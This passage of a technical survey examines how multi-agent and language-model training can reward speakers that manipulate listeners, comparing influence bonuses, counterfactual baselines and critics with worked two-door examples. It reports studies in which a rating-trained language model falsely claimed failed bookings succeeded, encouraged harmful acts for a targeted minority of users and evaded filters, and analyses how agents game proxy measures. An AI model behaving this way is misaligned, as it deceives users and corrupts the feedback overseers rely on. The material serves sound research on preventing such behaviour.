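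The sorting rule needs a small fix because it counts an episode as superior only if its return is strictly higher than the lowest one in the superior store. In the two-door example every success is worth 1, so after the first success the rule, taken literally, would put every later one with the failures. Exact ties are rare in most games, but the threshold for the superior store still never falls, so late in training an ordinary good episode can count as inferior because earlier ones were slightly better.

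Li and colleagues checked that the two stores work as intended. When they trained the first network only on episodes in which both agents rescued A, a new team quickly learned to rescue A, and when they used episodes in which both rescued C, the new team settled on C. In another test, they turned on the penalty after 2 million steps for a team stuck on a worse rescue, and the team's reward gradually rose. Replacing the two stores with one ordinary store hurt performance, and using both the bonus and the penalty worked better than using either alone.

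They also ran PMIC on six small games with simulated particles (10 seeds each), two robots whose joints are controlled by different agents (10 seeds), and six StarCraft battles (5 seeds). PMIC had the highest returns in all six particle games. In a chase with 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to cooperate, and VM3-AC took three times as long. PMIC also beat the other methods on the robots and improved on the leading method in StarCraft. In the one robot task where the researchers measured training time, PMIC added roughly a quarter to that of the underlying algorithm.

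This is much broader evidence than Consume/Explore provides, although one of the comparisons favors PMIC. VM3-AC caught no animals in the full rescue benchmark, which Li and colleagues attribute to its underlying learning algorithm rather than its use of mutual information. (They removed this problem when they ran the motivating example.) PMIC's weights also need tuning for each game, and performance falls if either is too large or too small. Li and colleagues do not prove that the method converges or finds the best policy.

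For manipulation, the more serious limit is that every benchmark has a single team reward. PMIC sorts episodes by that reward, so an episode in which a speaker gains 10 and a listener loses 5 would count as superior if the total is high enough. A designer could sort by the listener's return instead, but with several listeners, each would need a separate pair of stores. Sorting whole episodes is also coarse, because a good episode can contain a few harmful moves. Li and colleagues had this problem with the robots and addressed it by sorting stretches of 50 steps.

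### Paying the listener's reward outright

If a designer can already see the listener's reward, there is a simpler option, which is to leave out influence altogether and pay the speaker a share of what the listener gets. Jaques and colleagues call agents trained this way prosocial. The reward for agent k is

r_k = e_k + η Σ e_i, summed over all the other agents i

where e is each agent's task reward and η is the weight on the others. In the two-door example, with no task reward of its own and η = 1, the honest speaker earns 0.90, the coin-flipper 0.50 and the liar 0.10. Each lie lowers the speaker's pay, and rare messages earn no premium. Adding a constant to the listener's reward adds the same amount to every speaker's pay, so the choice of scale that caused trouble for the product makes no difference here.

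The designer loses a way to credit the speaker for influence. A speaker whose listener ignores it and always goes left receives 0.85 per round whatever it says, so it can't learn which messages would help. With five agents, most of the reward an agent receives from the others has nothing to do with its latest action. The influence term is meant to single out the moments when the speaker made a difference, but this also lets the speaker game it.

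At the weight of 0.85 that worked best for Jaques and colleagues, an agent benefits from giving up one apple if the others gain at least 1.18 between them. The formula also helps explain why some of their Cleanup agents ended up with nothing even though the collective reward was high. The sum is the same whichever agent eats the apples, and an agent cleaning the river can't pick any.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) measured this division of labour directly in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In their version of Cleanup, five agents that received their own reward plus a share of the others' true rewards collected 1,530 apples, the most of any method. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing in the whole run. Although the agents averaged about 300 apples each, their Nash welfare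 was only 70, because it is based on the geometric mean of the agents' returns and falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing.

Their own agents don't see anyone else's reward. Each one learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same model to the other agents' situations to estimate their rewards. The fairest version combined these estimates with a forecast of what each agent was about to earn and a penalty for being ahead of or behind the others. Every agent then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The total was about 12% lower, but Nash welfare rose to 270. When agents simply added the estimates to their own reward, without the penalty, they split into eaters and cleaners as before.

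This fix has two weaknesses. When each agent could see only part of the map, the version with the penalty collapsed because the forecasts became misleading. An agent that estimates another agent's reward from its own can also be wrong, and a speaker trained on such estimates would be rewarded for giving listeners what is valuable to the speaker. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, no method gave those two agents more apples.

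A designer can also choose whose reward counts. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), each agent adds the task rewards of its preferred neighbours in a network to its own, with separate weights for different kinds of neighbour. This does not protect an agent that nobody prefers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids task rewards and lets an agent try to increase another agent's control over its own future. That objective would penalize a speaker for locking a listener in a box or barring a door, but not for naming the wrong door, since the listener can still walk to either one.

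## Checking benefit against a counterfactual value

A speaker that receives a share of the listener's reward also gets credit for rewards the listener would have collected anyway. A designer can remove this unearned credit by subtracting an estimate of what the listener would have earned without the speaker's influence. The result, value influence, is the listener's estimated value given the speaker's action or message, minus its estimated value under a baseline. Value is the return an agent can expect from a given situation onward, and it is usually estimated by a learned model called a critic. Value influence is negative when the speaker makes the listener worse off, so it can serve as either a bonus or a penalty.

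### The Value of Interaction

In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang and colleagues developed the version that later methods build on. They call their measure the Value of Interaction and the training method that uses it EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence).

Suppose the listener takes some action. Given what the speaker is doing, let r be the listener's immediate reward, p(s′) the probability that its next state is s′, and V(s′) the value of that state. The listener's action value is then

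Q = r + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)

where γ is the discount factor. (Wang and colleagues also let V depend on the speaker's next state, which this simplified version leaves out.) For the baseline, the program averages over everything the speaker might have been doing, giving more weight to what it does more often when the listener is in this position. That produces an average reward r̄ and average probabilities p̄(s′):

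Q̄ = r̄ + γ Σ p̄(s′) V(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first, then multiplying and dividing by p(s′), gives

Q − Q̄ = (r − r̄) + γ Σ p(s′) [1 − p̄(s′)/p(s′)] V(s′)

The program can estimate the last term from ordinary play. At each step, it calculates γ[1 − p̄/p]V for the state the listener actually reached.

If the speaker makes no difference to where the listener goes, p and p̄ are equal and the bracket is zero for every state. The term also averages to zero if the speaker sends the listener to a different state of equal value. For example, if V equals v in every state, the sum is v(Σp − Σp̄) = v(1 − 1) = 0. An influence bonus based on a divergence would still reward the speaker for changing where the listener goes.

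Wang and colleagues compared EDTI with EITI, a purely informational bonus that equals log(p/p̄) regardless of the state's value. Since log x is always at least 1 − 1/x, the bracketed factor in EDTI is a lower bound on the EITI bonus. EDTI's transition term therefore resembles an informational bonus scaled by the value of the listener's new state.

The estimate can miss losses to the listener because the program only samples states that the listener reaches. If the speaker makes a valuable state impossible to reach, its loss drops out of the sum. In the two-door example, the listener can expect 0.85 behind the left door and 0.15 behind the right. Suppose the speaker bars the left door in 10% of rounds, and consider only the transition term, with γ = 1. The speaker receives (1 − 0.9) × 0.85 = 0.085 when the door is open and (1 − 0.1) × 0.15 = 0.135 when it is barred. The true differences from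 the baseline are +0.07 and −0.63. The speaker would gain by barring the door more often, up to 15% of rounds, where the two amounts become equal. If the listener still had a small chance of getting through a barred door, rare but very large penalties would correct the average, but with no chance of getting through, those penalties never occur.

### The secret-room test

In a maze called secret-room, two agents start in a large room connected by three doors to three small rooms. A switch in the large room opens all three doors, and a switch in each small room opens that room's door. The team receives 1,000 points only if both agents reach the upper-right room. One agent can affect the other's path through six switch-door pairs, only two of which lead to the reward.

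After 7,400 training updates, EITI's bonus was still similar for all three doors, while EDTI's was higher for the two useful pairs, and EDTI's agents scored higher. The EDTI bonus was noisy at first because the listener's value includes its curiosity bonus, which raises the value of any unexplored room. The useful pairs became easier to distinguish as the curiosity bonus shrank.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the other agent's value to the speaker's reward without subtracting a baseline. They tested this in a simpler maze with one door and two switches, where both agents have to reach the far side. EITI and EDTI agents learned to do so within 9,000 updates, but agents rewarded with the unsubtracted value did not. The other agent's value rises and falls with that agent's exploration, so the speaker's reward kept changing for reasons unrelated to the speaker's actions.

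The counterfactual takes time to learn, however. In the simpler maze, EITI's bonus highlighted the switches and the door within 100 updates, while EDTI's took up to 2,100 because it first had to learn the value of the listener's positions. Wang and colleagues concluded that EITI does better when every interaction leads towards the reward, and EDTI otherwise.

A later comparison doesn't fit that pattern. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) ran both methods ten times for 20,000 updates. In the secret-room task, EITI agents succeeded 46% of the time and EDTI agents 34%. In a task where two agents must push a heavy box together, EDTI averaged 136 points and EITI 75, although scores varied widely between runs. Fayad and Ibrahim had less reason to tune these two methods because they were testing their own, which scored highest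 in both tasks. Still, EDTI's advantage in secret-room seems to depend on implementation details.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' tasks share one team reward, so a speaker that trapped its partner would lose reward too. The experiments show that value influence can separate useful from pointless influence, but they don't test whether it restrains a speaker that gains when the listener loses.

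### Choosing the baseline

EDTI compares what the speaker did with what it usually does. A designer could also compare it with silence, or with messages picked at random. This choice can change whether a speaker appears helpful or harmful. The table uses the original two-door listener, which follows 90% of messages:

| Speaker | Listener's return | Against no speaker | Against the speaker's own messages, shuffled | Against uniform messages |
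|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | +0.05 | +0.204 | +0.40 |
| Coin-flipping | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Liar | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.204 | −0.40 |
| Always "right" | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.28 |

For the shuffled baseline, the program replaces each message with one from another round, so the listener hears "left" and "right" as often as before but the messages are unrelated to the doors. With the honest speaker's messages shuffled, the listener goes left 78% of the time and finds the reward with probability 0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.22 = 0.696, which is 0.204 lower than with the real messages. Shuffling a coin-flipper's messages changes nothing, so their measured benefit is zero even though the listener would earn 0.35 more in silence. A speaker that always says "right" also scores zero, although it lowers the listener's reward by 0.63.

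Comparing against uniform messages overstates the honest speaker's benefit even more. Uniform messages lower the listener's return to 0.50, so the speaker gets credit for the full increase from 0.50 to 0.90, although the listener could have reached 0.85 alone.

If the baseline averages over the speaker's policy after the speaker has seen the doors, the honest speaker and the liar both score exactly zero, as they did with the influence bonus. The coin-flipper's value influence is either +0.40 or −0.40 and averages zero.

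Comparing the team's return before and after it learns to communicate doesn't avoid the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a higher return alone doesn't show that messages carry information, because agents can babble and still coordinate by other means.

### When the baseline affects learning

The choice of baseline often affects training less than you would expect from the table. When the left door has the reward, the message "left" gives the listener 0.90 and "right" gives it 0.10. Subtracting the same baseline from both leaves the difference at 0.80, so a speaker rewarded for signed value influence learns to tell the truth with any of these baselines.

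Two recent papers prove versions of this for teams of language models that communicate in text. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The paper's method, CCPO, rewards the Thinker with the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. The paper proves that this subtraction doesn't change the average direction of learning, as long as the Solver's solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can also make learning less noisy, but only if the solo score is a good enough baseline.

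CCPO beat a shared reward on a test of competition-style mathematics with all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On one, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% with one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% with another. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward. Li and colleagues say the subtraction also discourages free-riding, but they prove that it cannot change which messages training favours on average, at least before the rescaling that follows.

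In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assign credit to each message by comparing it with other messages the same model might have written at that point. They prove that comparing it with what would happen if the agent were removed shifts the credit of all these messages by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. They treat this shift as a bias, but a designer worried about manipulation needs to know its size, because it measures whether the listener would be better off without the speaker. If a speaker's possible messages all do equal damage, comparing them with each other gives the speaker zero credit, just as the shuffled baseline does for the speaker that always says "right".

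The baseline does affect learning when the designer doesn't penalize losses. Suppose the baseline is what the listener would earn if the speaker stayed silent, judged separately for each round. When the left door has the reward, an unaided listener earns 1. Even an honest message leaves it slightly worse off, so the speaker earns nothing whether it lies or tells the truth. When the right door has the reward, an unaided listener earns 0, and a truthful "right" is worth 0.90. This happens in 15% of rounds, so the honest speaker averages 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135. A speaker that always says "right" averages the same, although its listener earns only 0.22.

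Gating is even worse when the baseline averages over the speaker's policy after the speaker has seen the doors. The honest speaker then earns nothing, while the coin-flipper earns 0.40 in half the rounds and loses nothing in the others, an average of 0.20.

### Harm followed by help

A speaker can also exploit a baseline it can lower. Suppose the speaker can move the reward behind a door chosen by coin flip before the listener arrives. An unaided listener would then earn 0.50 instead of 0.85. If the speaker then truthfully announces where the reward is, a listener who follows 90% of messages earns 0.90.

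| Stage | Listener's expected return | Payment if losses are free | Payment if losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speaker acts | 0.85 | – | – |
| Speaker moves the reward at random | 0.50 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Speaker tells the truth | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A speaker that only tells the truth earns 0.05 whether or not the rule counts losses. If the rule ignores losses, a speaker that moves the reward first earns 0.40 for the same honest message, even though the listener still ends up with 0.90. A speaker that could repeatedly lower the listener's prospects from 0.90 to 0.50 and restore them would earn another 0.40 each time, but these extra cycles earn nothing if the rule counts losses.

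Deducting losses works only if the program measures the harmful step. In the communication experiment of Jaques and colleagues, the influence bonus covered messages but not ordinary actions. If a designer replaced that bonus with value influence, a speaker that moved the reward with an ordinary action would still receive 0.40 for the message that followed, with no deduction. The same happens if the program calculates the unaided return only after the speaker has moved the reward. To prevent this, the designer has to set the baseline before the speaker's first action and count everything the speaker does after that.

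A baseline without the speaker is hard to obtain because the program would have to run whole episodes without it, and removing an agent changes more than its influence. In Harvest, it also removes a competitor for the apples, so a speaker that ate its own share and interfered with nobody would be penalized for every apple the listener might have eaten instead. Replacing the speaker with an agent that eats normally but sends no messages would be fairer, but the designer has to decide what counts as normal.

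Counting all losses from a fixed starting point makes the total payment equal to the listener's final return minus a constant. In the table, the 0.50 in the middle cancels out, leaving 0.90 − 0.85. The speaker cannot change the 0.85, so its incentives are the same as if it received the listener's return. Subtracting the constant can make it easier to see which action helped, but it gives the speaker no new reason to help. The potential-based bonuses covered earlier differ because they also subtract the final value, so the speaker gains nothing by improving it.

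### Errors in the value estimate

The calculations so far assume that the program has the true value of each message to the listener. In practice, it uses a critic to estimate that value, and the estimate depends heavily on what information the critic receives.

Kölle and colleagues calculate value influence from the listener's own value function, which takes the listener's observations and the message as inputs, but not whether the message is true. Suppose an honest speaker has taught the two-door listener to expect a reward of 0.90 after hearing "right". If the speaker now says "right" when the reward is on the left, the value function still predicts 0.90. Compared with silence, the lie has a value influence of +0.05, although the listener will receive only 0.10 on average. A true "right" and a false one receive the same bonus because the value function has the same inputs in both cases.

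The critic would lower its estimate with experience. If the estimate is a simple average that already includes 150 honest "right" messages, a speaker that says "right" in every round will push it below 0.85 in about 12 rounds. But this correction lowers the bonus for both true and false "right" messages, so the speaker still gets no signal about which ones were false.

Kölle and colleagues use a uniform average over the messages the speaker didn't send as their baseline, which adds another difficulty. With two messages, value influence is the listener's expected return after the message it heard minus its expected return after the other. After a long run of honest messages, the listener expects 0.90 after either message, so the speaker earns no bonus for honesty. If the right door's reward were twice as large, the listener would expect 1.80 after "right" and 0.90 after "left", and the speaker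 would earn a bonus for saying "right" whether or not it was true.

A critic that also receives the reward's position during training can avoid this, because it can learn that a false "right" is worth 0.10. Wang and colleagues' training gives the program every agent's state, which makes such a critic possible. The critic still has to learn the correct values, and the evidence on whether it does is discouraging.

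Chen and colleagues measured how well a critic ranks alternative messages in a team of two language models. They could check it because everything these models read is stored text. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. The program returns to the point where one model was about to write a message.
2. It samples several alternative messages from that model and inserts each of them in turn.
3. The rest of the team finishes the task several times from each alternative.
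4. Each message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

With four continuations per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations. The correlation between two such references was 0.73, and a critic that learned from the same runs reached 0.29. A two-model team trained with C3 was 8.28 points more accurate on mathematics problems than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods, averaged over five training runs.

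This accuracy applies to comparisons between messages, which are easier than judging whether the speaker helps at all. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of each estimate's noise is σ²n²/(B(n − 1)), where n is the number of alternatives, B is the total number of continuations, and σ² is how much the score varies after a given message. In the two-door example, four alternatives with four continuations each would give a typical error of about 0.17. That is much smaller than the 0.80 gap between a truthful message and a lie, but more than three times the 0.05 by which an honest speaker beats silence. Detecting that 0.05 with reasonable confidence would take about 350 rounds with the speaker and 350 without.

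C3 also needs a situation that the program can restore exactly. If the outcome depends on something that was never recorded, such as the state of an outside website, the guarantee no longer holds. The program also can't return a person to their state before they heard a persuasive message.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method in its collection that estimates the counterfactual credit of individual messages, and notes that the computation grows with the length of the run and the number of messages. *MUTE* (2026) defines a message's value as the return the team would lose if none of its recipients saw it. Calculating this with a critic for every message takes a lot of computation, so a second model learns to predict the result. The estimate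 then contains the errors of both the critic and the second model.

*SCoUT* (2026) removes one sender's message from a listener's mailbox and keeps the others. This isolates each sender's contribution, but it can miss influence that senders exert together. Suppose two senders both falsely say "right", and either message alone would mislead the listener. Removing one changes nothing, so neither sender is penalized for the harm. Two senders that give the same useful warning would also get no credit. To catch a coordinated lie, the program would have to remove both messages at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of senders.

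If the environment has the correct answer, the designer may not need a critic for messages. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards a message for how far it moves teammates towards the correct option. If a true report raises the probability of the correct option from one quarter to one half for each of two teammates, its reward is two bits, one per teammate. A lucky guess with no evidence behind it earns no positive information reward, even if it moves teammates towards the correct option, and neither does faithfully repeating an incorrect report. This removes the advantage that lies get from a critic that has no access to the truth, but it works only for tasks whose correct answer is already known.

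### Rewarding harm with a signed measure

Even an accurate, signed measure of benefit protects the listener only if the designer rewards the speaker for increasing it. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao reward their Reciprocators for harming an agent that has harmed them.

A Reciprocator's bonus is its value influence on the other agent multiplied by B, its balance with that agent before the current step. The program also subtracts this value influence from B, so each favour or punishment settles part of the balance.

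Suppose another agent lowers the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, so the balance B is −2. If the Reciprocator then lowers the other agent's expected return by 1, it earns (−2) × (−1) = 2, and the balance rises to −1. Doing the same again earns 1 and brings the balance to zero, where further punishment earns nothing. If the Reciprocator had instead raised the other agent's expected return by 1 while the balance was still −2, it would have lost 2.

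Zhou and colleagues tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two ordinary self-interested learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant mutual betrayal. A self-interested learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03. In a second game, agents can collect their own coins or take the other agent's, which lowers that agent's score. Two Reciprocators learned to leave each other's coins alone, and each averaged about 8 points per 32-step episode, compared with about 2 reported for an earlier method that models how its opponent learns.

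The punishment therefore seems to benefit both agents in the end, at least in these two-player games. But it works by changing what the other agent learns. If that agent has stopped learning, or can't tell why it is being punished, it suffers the loss without any later benefit, and the Reciprocator still gets its bonus.

The baseline also causes a problem here, because Zhou and colleagues average over the other agent's own policy. An agent that behaves predictably therefore has almost no measured influence, whether it helps or harms. In one run, an ordinary learner became a reliable cooperator, its measured influence fell to zero, and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The exploitation then pushed the Reciprocator's bonus below zero, the learner started to betray it more often, and the two returned to cooperation before the cycle began again. By the same logic, an agent that steals at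 every opportunity would add no new debt once the baseline reflected the theft. Zhou and colleagues update the baseline slowly, using several stored episodes, so that an opponent can't quickly reset what counts as normal, but this only delays the problem.

The method that Fayad and Ibrahim proposed in 2021 also uses other agents' values, but it discards the sign. Their influence function is the average of

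(Q_i − y_i)², with y_i = r_i + γQ_i(next state)

over the other agents i. Q_i is the estimated value of agent i after the speaker has repeatedly taken the action under review, and y_i is a target made of the agent's reward and the estimated value of its next state. The speaker learns to keep this number small. Fayad and Ibrahim's reasoning is that teammates whose values are close to their targets are reaching their goals more efficiently.

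But the gap can also be small when an agent does predictably badly. In the two-door example, suppose Q equals the listener's average return and y is its actual reward in the round. The average squared gap is 0.09 for the honest speaker, 0.25 for the coin-flipper, and 0.09 for the liar. This measure penalises noise, which several of the baselines above miss, but it can't distinguish the liar from the honest speaker.

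The influence function helped in cooperative games. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, removing it raised collisions from 0.19 to 0.38 per episode and left the agents farther from the landmarks. With six agents, the influence function still reduced collisions but made almost no difference to distance. Fayad and Ibrahim also checked that their estimates were close to the true gap, but this doesn't show that closing the gap helps anyone. In their one game with opposed interests, the agents had to hide a target from an adversary, so the game tested how well they could mislead another agent, not whether the measure would stop them from doing so.

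## When the measure of benefit is itself manipulated

A signed bonus with a fixed baseline rewards a speaker for raising the listener's return. But the training program measures how well off the listener is only through a proxy, such as a rating or a critic's estimate, and a speaker may be able to raise the proxy without helping the listener. Even an accurate proxy can leave out a harm.

The two-door example can show four versions of the problem. The listener earns 0.85 on its own and follows any message it gets 90% of the time.

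| What the speaker does | Measured benefit | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades the listener that an empty room is as good as the reward, then flips a coin for each message | +0.15 | The listener finds the reward in only 50% of rounds |
| Names the wrong door, then tells the listener, which can't check, that it found the reward | +0.15 | The listener finds the reward in only 10% of rounds |
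| Tells the truth until the listener forgets which door usually pays | +0.40 | The listener's return without the speaker has fallen to 0.50 |
| Sends no messages, but moves a neighbour's reward behind the left door whenever that door is empty | +0.15 | The neighbour loses 0.15 |

### Changing what the listener wants

In Cleanup and Harvest, the environment fixes each agent's task reward, so apples are always what it is rewarded for. A person's wants can change, and so can the reward of an agent that learns it from people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice would then be truly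 satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which one fixed function scores every action. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state. This covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. When the AI takes action a in state s, the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′ follow the probabilities

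T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. The designer still has to decide which θ should score each step. Over H steps, numbered from 0, three obvious choices are

- initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁)
- current preferences: Σ R_θₜ(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁)
- final preferences: Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the "natural" evolution of θ, which is how θ would change if the AI did nothing at every step. An AI influences the person if it makes θ change differently, and an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. Side effects count, so the AI doesn't have to be aiming at the change.

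In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. His two selves rate the AI's actions very differently:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original self | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his original self and the interaction lasts three steps. The totals depend on whose ratings count:

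| Preferences that score each step | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 30 |
| Current | 100 | 30 |
| Final | 300 | 30 |

With current preferences, the AI loses 100 at the first step, while Bob still objects, and then gains 100 at each later step. Over two steps, showing him the theories yields 0 and doing nothing yields 20, so converting him is worthwhile only over three or more steps. With final preferences, converting him is best even over a single step, because his original objection never counts.

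Initial preferences protect Bob here only because the measurement began before he changed. If he were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same rule would give 300 for showing him the theories and −300 for stopping, even though stopping would let him return to his former self. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial preferences can also push a person away from who they were. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although each step is worth −10 by his new standards.

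A designer could instead score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. This avoids locking in whatever the person wanted at the start. It still produces the unhappy poet, though, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. It also gives the AI no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. A stricter rule would require the AI to leave the natural evolution of the person's preferences unchanged, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy this allows is to do nothing.

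Carroll and colleagues' proposal permits influence if the AI's policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats under one of these reward functions without doing worse under another. Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores worse than inaction under his original reward function, so the AI again does nothing. The rule is safe for Bob, but it also blocks changes that many people would welcome. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

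Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the possible actions and their effects. No rule that uses only this information can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If one kind of influence is legitimate and the other isn't, the designer has to specify that separately.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's ratings are accurate, his later satisfaction outweighs his first objection only if his two selves use comparable scales and their ratings can be added up. Defending current preferences as the right measure therefore relies on both assumptions. Letting his original self object more strongly the longer the interaction lasts would not help, because his converted self could raise its rating in response, and the two could go on like this forever.

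Looking less far ahead isn't a reliable fix either. It would prevent Bob's conversion, but a recommender that looks only one step ahead is rewarded for serving clickbait, since the user's disillusionment comes later. Looking further ahead would remove the incentive to serve clickbait but create one to convert Bob.

### Ratings that rise while results get worse

A speaker can also corrupt the report of whether the listener's wants have been met, without changing the wants themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained to maximise users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, they rated its answers, and an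 algorithm made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

In one setting, users asked the model to make bookings, such as flights, and the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

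An average rating across users might not reveal this. In one version, only 2% of the users who came for therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful answers, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

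Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures, which worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

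All the users in the experiment were simulated, and some of their ratings were deliberately unrealistic. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. The experiment does show that a model can find and exploit such a minority if one exists.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

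In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those that classifiers flagged as moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This fits the simulations, but it doesn't establish that training on ratings caused the behaviour or that users were harmed. The classifiers flagged only potential harm and were sometimes wrong, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

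Waiting before asking for a rating would catch only some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that some users soon regretted sending personal messages written by the AI, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. Their later ratings would presumably be as favourable as their first ones.

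### Dependence

The forgetful listener in the two-door example still has accurate feedback and its original preferences, but it now picks a door at random without the speaker. If the program lowers the baseline to match this unaided performance, the speaker's measured benefit rises from 0.05 to 0.40. This gives the speaker an incentive to help in ways that teach the listener nothing.

Fixing the baseline at 0.85 before the speaker's first action removes that reason, as it did for a speaker that created a problem in order to solve it. But the program also has to count the rounds when the speaker is away. If the speaker is present in a fraction f of rounds, the dependent listener averages

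0.90f + 0.50(1 − f)

which falls below 0.85 once the speaker misses more than one round in eight. A program that measures benefit only while the speaker is present would miss this loss.

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They count a loss as disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Some of the conversations they studied seem to show that kind of loss. Users consulted the AI dozens or hundreds of times about work, health and family, and asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some were distressed about message limits. In about a quarter of the usage patterns the study examined, users lacked other sources of support or had rejected them.

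A designer who measures benefit by whether people come back would count heavy use as success. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which people used either a flattering AI or a less flattering one. Those who used the flattering one trusted it more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to return. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person. This may be partly because the flattering AI mentioned that person and their point of view less often.

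### Gains at someone else's expense

The other person in the conflict had no say in the ratings. Any measure of the listener's benefit leaves out third parties unless the designer adds them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The manager does benefit, and the assistant need not intend to harm the others.

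Yang and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They compared two ways of training the assistant. One rewarded it for increasing the user's empowerment, here the mutual information between the user's next three actions and the state that follows. The other rewarded it for working out the user's goal and helping to reach it. They then calculated

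bystander's loss = empowerment with a random assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

where both terms refer to the bystander, discounted and added up over an episode. The table shows how often the loss was positive, in 100 random layouts for each row:

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
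| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

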